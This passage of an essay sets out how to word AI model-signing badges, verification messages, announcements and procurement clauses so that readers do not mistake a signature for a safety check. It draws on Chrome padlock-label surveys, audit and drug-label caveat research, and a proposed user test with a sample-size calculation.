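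Auditors might also neglect rules that are harder to check than signing. An auditor with one day per supplier could finish the signing check in half a day and be tempted to skimp on the evaluations. None of the official texts includes evidence on whether this happens. The remedy would be to keep the signing rule and record test results separately, so that a missing test is easy to notice. A contract could do the same by stating what the signature covers and which tests the supplier has carried out.

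## How to word a model-signing assurance

Contract clauses, hub badges and command-line messages all have to state briefly what a signature establishes. There seem to be no published tests of such wording for AI models. Google's Chrome team did test labels for the browser padlock, and the label it chose shows why it matters what such tests measure.

### Seven labels beside the padlock

Felt, Reeder and colleagues looked for icons and words that non-experts could understand (*Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, 2016). They settled on a green lock for encrypted pages, a black circle for unencrypted ones and a red triangle for faulty encryption, and wrote seven labels for each. In November 2015 they showed 6,462 people in the United States a browser mock-up with one of the 21 combinations of icon and label. About 300 people saw each combination, so about 2,100 of them saw the green lock.

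Survey respondents rated how safe they would feel on the site, and said what somebody might do to them there and how they would proceed. The table gives some of their answers for the green lock. The first column of figures combines "somewhat", "very" and "extremely" safe.

| Label | Would feel at least somewhat safe | Might get malware | Might have data stolen | None of the listed threats | Would browse normally |
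| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| https | 68% | 15% | 10% | 64% | 51% |
| Secure | 69% | 15% | 12% | 65% | 41% |
| Secure site | 64% | 18% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| Encrypted | 65% | 22% | 15% | 56% | 33% |
| Safe | 64% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 37% |
| Secure and private | 61% | 23% | 18% | 53% | 31% |
| Private | 60% | 24% | 22% | 51% | 25% |

Encryption does not stop a website from spreading malware, so a respondent who understood the lock would have ticked that threat. For every label, at least half of the respondents ticked no threat. Felt and colleagues concluded that people took the marks as signs of security in general, not of a secure connection.

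They still chose "Secure". It and "https" had done well on all three questions, and "Secure" was less technical. But a label did well if people felt safe, expected no threats and carried on browsing. Expedited Security's *Chrome's 'Secure' indicator was designed to make users proceed* (2021) objects that the study favoured words that made users "feel safe and proceed" over words that helped them understand what they were connecting to. The company sells HTTPS identity services, as it admits, but it is right about the scoring. A label that made people comfortable on a phishing site would have counted as a success by these measures.

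The company's claim that nobody measured comprehension is too strong. The question about threats measured it at least partly, though the researchers interpreted the answers as a measure of trust.

The SSL Store's *Why Chrome Tells You That HTTPS Sites are "Secure"*, on a certificate seller's blog, interprets the same answers differently, concluding that "Private" gave the least false reassurance because more people who saw it thought of malware. But they also worried more about stolen data, which encryption does protect unless the site is dishonest. They seem to have been more suspicious in general rather than better informed. The gap between the two worries was 2 percentage points for "Private", 3 for "Secure" and 7 for "Encrypted", the most literal of the plain words. Gaps this small could be chance, but they give some reason to prefer a literal description to a word that is merely less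 reassuring.

Chrome added "Secure" to the address bar in 2016 and removed it in September 2018. The Chromium Blog said that security should be the unmarked default, and did not say that the word had misled anyone. VentureBeat's *Chrome will remove Secure label on HTTPS sites in September* (2018) called the removal "an odd decision" and expressed a preference for seeing the green label before logging in or entering card details, but a phishing page with a certificate would have shown the same label.

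### Seven wording rules

These results, together with the evidence on badges, scan labels and padlocks, support seven rules for anyone who writes about signed models.

1. Name the signer and give the date. Anyone can make a valid signature, and "unchanged" means little unless readers know since when. The date should come from an independent record, such as Sigstore's public log, because a thief could otherwise backdate a signature to before the key was stolen.
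2. Say what was checked and by whom. A hub's check covers the hub's copy, and only a check on the user's own computer covers the copy she is about to run.
3. Say what was not checked. The caveat should name the likeliest wrong conclusion, that the model is harmless or behaves well. A full list of limitations would bury it.
4. Keep the results of signature checks, scans and evaluations apart. Merging scanner reports is how malicious Skops files came to be labelled "Safe" on Hugging Face.
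5. Avoid "safe", "trusted" and "verified" on its own. In the survey of practitioners, `safe_mode` raised comfort about three times as much as the plainer `weights_only`. "Signature verified by the hub" is acceptable, because readers can see what somebody verified and who did it.
6. Put the details one click away, but keep the main caveat on the badge. Few of Chrome's users ever opened the panel behind the padlock. The details need plain language too, since people who picked out the certificate information in the 2022 survey mostly described it as "security related", according to von Zezschwitz and colleagues.
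7. Warn people when a check fails instead of rewarding success. Beside the same black circle, 58% of Felt and colleagues' respondents said they would leave a page marked "Not secure", compared with 38% for one marked "http".

Apple already follows several of these rules. According to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*, macOS checks a signature to confirm that an app from outside the App Store comes from an identified developer and that nobody has altered it. Apple also scans such apps for malware, and it describes the scan separately. A post on the Apple Developer Forums reproduces the message that appears when a user first opens the text editor BBEdit: "Apple checked it for malicious software and none was detected." The user learns who checked the app, what they checked for and what they found, and "none was detected" allows for malware that Apple missed. The message would be better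 if it also gave the date of the scan and the developer's name.

### Separate claims that a program can check

A badge has room for one or two sentences, but a file published with the model can hold much more. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers sign separate claims and tie each one to the model's hash, so that nobody can attach the claims to a different model. Some claims describe the training, including the data, code, software versions and settings. These support claim 4 on the ladder, that the model was made as described. The others, which the paper calls release claims, describe the finished model.

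| Release claim | Rungs of the ladder it can support |
| --- | --- |
| Name, version and hash, optionally with the signer's identity | 1; also 2 and 3 if the signer is named and the signature checked |
| File formats, such as a guarantee that no file is a pickle | 5, in part |
| Whether the model comes with custom code | 5, in part |
| Scan results, with the scanners' versions | 5, in part |
| A summary of evaluations | 6, in part |
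| The permissions the model needs, such as network access | None directly, but it helps to limit the damage |

Before a company uses a model, a program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate compares these claims with the company's rules. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and is in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing and possible fixes, such as repackaging it in another format. Even with a valid signature, this model would not have passed, because the format rule is separate.

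This is a good way to apply the rule about separate results, but it has weaknesses. The publisher makes most of the claims about its own model. The gate can repeat the scan and check the file format, but it can hardly confirm which data went into the training. Tan and colleagues envisage only minimal evaluations, such as quick tests that the model works at all, and these are weak evidence for claim 6. The signer's identity should also be compulsory. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors. They have published a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

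A company could also undo the benefit by showing employees only the gate's decision. Tan and colleagues describe the gate as guarding "trusted environments", and an engineer who sees "admitted to trusted environment" on a dashboard can misread it as "safe", just as the developer misread "signed". The dashboard should list each claim separately and mark any that nobody has made.

### Four rewrites

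The names and dates in the rewritten versions are examples.

#### A hub badge

The badge in NVIDIA's catalog reads "Signed". A fuller version would be:

> Files unchanged since signed by NVIDIA, 3 March 2026. Contents and behaviour not checked.

On the page for Meta's Llama 3.1, a visitor would now see that the signer was NVIDIA, not Meta.

The first sentence is true only if the hub has compared its stored files with the signature. If it hasn't, the badge should read "Signed by NVIDIA, 3 March 2026. Check the signature after downloading. Signing is not a safety check." The second sentence of the fuller version would be false on a hub that also scans its models. Such a hub could replace it with "Signing is not a safety check" and show the scan result on a separate line.

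Fourteen words won't fit on every screen. Felt and colleagues required their icons to work without text on small screens, and a phone might have room only for "Signed by NVIDIA". This label omits the caveat, but it names the signer and contains no promise of safety. Tapping it could open a panel with the caveat, the list of signed files, the time of the hub's last check and the command for repeating it.

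#### "Verification succeeded"

NVIDIA tells users to expect the message "Verification succeeded" when a model passes the signature check. The message doesn't show what was verified. This matters because a similar program, GitHub's tool for checking attestations, used to report success if a file had any attestation, even one that only listed the software's components. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), the tool now looks for provenance unless the user asks for something else, and it prints the rules it applied.

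A signing tool could print:

> The signature is valid. All 3 files match the list signed by releases@example.com on 3 March 2026, and no unsigned files were found. This check does not cover malicious code or model behaviour.

If the user has told the tool to ignore unsigned files, the message should give the number ignored.

Failures need just as much care, because they call for different responses:

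> Do not load this model. The file tokenizer.json has changed since releases@example.com signed it.

> Do not load this model. The files match their signature, but the signer is models@example.net. You expected releases@example.com.

In the first case, the user can download the file again from the publisher. In the second, she has to find out whether the publisher has changed its signing account or somebody is impersonating it.

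This wording has no effect on an automated script, which normally checks only whether the command succeeded. For scripts, the tool has to require someone to specify the expected signer before it runs, as Sigstore's software does.

#### A product announcement

NVIDIA's announcement describes signing as a way to "verify trust before deployment" and ends by saying that it helps organisations "have confidence in every model they deploy". A user can verify a signature, but she has to decide for herself whether to trust the signer. A more exact version would be:

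> NVIDIA now signs every model it publishes in NGC, just before publication. You can check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate to find out whether your copy has changed since signing. The signature does not show whether the model contains malicious code, gives correct answers or suits your purpose. We publish scan and evaluation results separately.

The last sentence belongs in the assurance only if the results exist. Careful readers will understand from "just before publication" that the signature can't reveal tampering during training or packaging.

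This version is duller, and a marketing department might object that half of it is about what signing can't do. The assurance could open with a concrete benefit: "If somebody tampers with a copy on a mirror site, you can now detect it." That is a strong selling point, and it is true for users who check the signature.

#### A procurement clause

A short clause might read "The model must have a valid signature." A supplier could satisfy it with a key made that morning. A fuller clause would be:

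> (1) The supplier will sign all files of each model version it delivers, using the identity named in Schedule A. (2) The buyer will check the signature against that identity before each deployment and will reject any version with changed, missing or unsigned files. (3) A valid signature is evidence only of who signed the files and that they have not changed since. It is not evidence of testing. (4) The supplier will provide malware scan results and evaluation results as separate documents. Each will name the tester, the date, the method and the hashes of the files tested. (5) The supplier will notify the buyer within 24 hours of learning that somebody has misused its signing identity or build pipeline.

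The hashes in point 4 tie the reports to the delivered files. The clause includes point 5 because malicious packages like TanStack's would have met the first two points. A lawyer would have to add remedies and adapt the clause to local law.

The auditor's form then needs separate boxes for the signature, the scan and the evaluation, with "not supplied" as a possible entry in each.

### Whether readers take in caveats

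The obvious objection to careful wording is that people rarely read disclaimers. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* accurately warns that attestations "are not a guarantee that an artifact is secure", but the warning is near the end of a documentation page. A programmer who sees the green check mark on npm, which GitHub owns, may never see the warning.

Even people who read a caveat may not change their minds. In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, a 2012 experiment on company audits, German auditors and users of financial statements read a summary of a firm's accounts with either a bare audit opinion or one that included the explanations required by an international standard. Auditors and users disagreed about what auditors are responsible for, and the explanations did not narrow the gap.

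Stating the level of assurance helps readers only somewhat. *Managing Expectations* (2025) reports an experiment in which MBA students understood that "limited" assurance of a company's sustainability report was weaker than "reasonable" assurance, but lowered their confidence less than experienced auditors did. Readers might likewise place too much confidence in a badge marked "basic verification".

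Research on medicines is more encouraging. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises a randomised trial by Schwartz and Woloshin (2011). They found a misreading much like that of "signed": 39% of respondents thought the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "extremely effective" drugs. In one part of the trial, people chose between two drugs with the same known benefits and harms, one of which had been on the market eight years longer. A slide published by the National Academies shows that 66% of people given no explanation chose the newer drug. Among those given a short note explaining that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after many people have used a new drug, 47% chose the newer one. Notes that gave only the facts worked as well as notes that told people what to do.

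The drug note may have worked better because it described something that could happen to the reader, while the audit text explained professional duties. This is only a plausible explanation, since the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, a caveat such as "may still contain malicious code" would probably work better than "integrity verification only". Both experiments showed the text to people who had agreed to take part. The drug trial therefore shows that a short caveat can change decisions once people read it, but not how many visitors to a model hub would read one.

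Sellers may also treat a disclaimer as permission to promise more. A review, *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice*, describes a study in which supplements with the FDA's disclaimer carried an average of 7.4 claims, compared with 5.5 for those without it. This is probably partly because American law requires the disclaimer for certain claims. Even so, a hub that adds "behaviour not checked" to its badge shouldn't then call its models "trusted" in the headline.

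### Slower adoption and uneasy users

Caveats might also discourage publishers from signing. Google proposed badges partly as a reward for signing, and a badge that draws attention to what nobody checked is a smaller reward. Responses to the padlock labels suggest that the loss could be real, since 41% of people would have browsed normally with "Secure" and only 25% with "Private". There is no comparable evidence for models.

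The worst outcome would be a signed model that looked riskier than an unsigned one because only the signed one had a caveat. Research on food labels suggests that this could happen. According to *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*, most American consumers misread statements about how strong the evidence for a health claim is, and take them as a rating of the product's quality. Developers might likewise take "behaviour not checked" to mean that the model behaves badly. A hub can avoid the unfair comparison by putting the same sentence on every model that nobody has evaluated, and changing only the part about the signature:

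> No signature, so changes to the files cannot be detected this way. Contents and behaviour not checked.

A neutral mark may also unsettle people, as it did when shoppers saw a settings icon in place of the padlock. Simply removing positive marks wouldn't reassure them, because only 6% of respondents in that survey mentioned the absence of a warning as an important sign. But those shoppers were used to the padlock. A hub that uses plain wording from the start won't have to take away a familiar reassurance, as Chrome did.

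Some unease is appropriate. A developer is right to hesitate if nobody has tested a model on questions about refunds. The wording is inadequate if it leads her to give up on signed models altogether or leaves her unsure what to do next. A link to the evaluation results, or to instructions for running her own tests, would help with both problems.

### Warnings while most models are unsigned

The rule to warn on failure currently works poorly for missing signatures. If 1 in 20 models on a hub were signed, a warning on the others would appear on 95% of model pages, and users would soon stop noticing it. Chrome had the same problem with unencrypted websites. According to a 2018 Chromium Blog post, there had previously been too many to mark them all with a strong red warning.

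Chrome dealt with this by starting where the danger was greatest. In January 2017 it began to mark unencrypted pages that collected passwords or card details as "Not secure". It then extended the label to pages where people entered any data and to private browsing, as described in Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. In July 2018 it began to label all unencrypted pages, at first in grey. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that in October 2026 Chrome would start asking for permission by default before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Such sites had become so rare that the median user in a trial of the new setting saw less than one warning a week.

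Model hubs could follow the same path. A signature that doesn't match the files justifies a strong warning now, because a mismatch should be rare and means something is wrong. A missing signature needs only a neutral note for most models. It deserves a warning sooner if the publisher normally signs, since the unsigned release might be an intruder's work. As signing spreads, hubs can extend the warning to other publishers' unsigned models.

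People can also read too much into warnings. When Felt and colleagues showed the label "Not secure" on an unencrypted page, 51% of respondents thought somebody might try to install malware, although the label described only the connection. "Unsafe model" would be a bad warning for a missing signature, because most unsigned models are presumably harmless.

### Testing the wording on readers

These rewrites are guesses until somebody tests them. A hub could show people a mock-up of a model's page and ask which of the seven claims on the ladder they infer from it. Each person would see one version, chosen at random: no badge, "Signed", "Signed and verified" or the longer badge. The group without a badge is necessary because some people will assume that any model on a well-known hub is safe.

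The participants should be people who choose or approve models, including purchasing and compliance staff, and they shouldn't know beforehand that the study is about signatures. They would first explain in their own words what the badge means. Then they would mark each claim, worded in everyday language, as "the badge means this", "it doesn't mean this" or "not sure".

Both kinds of question are useful because they can give very different results. In another part of their study, Felt and colleagues asked 733 Chrome users, most of them probably keen on technology, to describe the green lock in their own words. Only about 3% wrote that it meant the website was trustworthy. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues later gave people a list of options, 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data, though the two groups also differed.

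An answer would count as exact understanding if the person accepted claim 1, that the files are unchanged, and accepted none of claims 4 to 7, which cover how the model was made, malicious code, behaviour and suitability. Without the requirement to accept claim 1, a badge that people found meaningless would get a perfect score. Claims 2 and 3, about the key and its owner, are better reported separately because a badge that reads only "Signed" doesn't name anyone. Comfort should not count as success, as it did in the flawed test that produced "Secure".

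The necessary number of participants depends on the improvement the hub wants to detect. Let p₁ be the share who understand the old badge exactly and p₂ the share who understand the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The padlock survey found 11% exact understanding, which can stand in for the unknown figure for "Signed". If the new badge raised it to 25%, n would be 7.85 × 0.2854 / 0.0196, or about 115 people per group. Detecting a rise to only 18% would take about 394.

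Comparing the longer badge with each of the other three versions takes three tests, which makes a false result by chance more likely. With a standard correction, detecting the rise from 11% to 25% requires about 153 people per group, or 612 in all. That is many more than the 53 practitioners in the survey about `safe_mode`, but a hub with millions of users could recruit them in a few days.

The test should end by asking participants to choose one of two models for answering customers' questions, a signed one that got 80% of a set of refund questions right or an unsigned one that got 90%. Some people might reasonably prefer the signed model because they fear tampering, so no single answer is correct. But if many more people chose it when the badge read "Signed and verified" than when they saw the longer badge, and explained that somebody had checked it, the shorter wording would be misleading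 them about which model suits the job.
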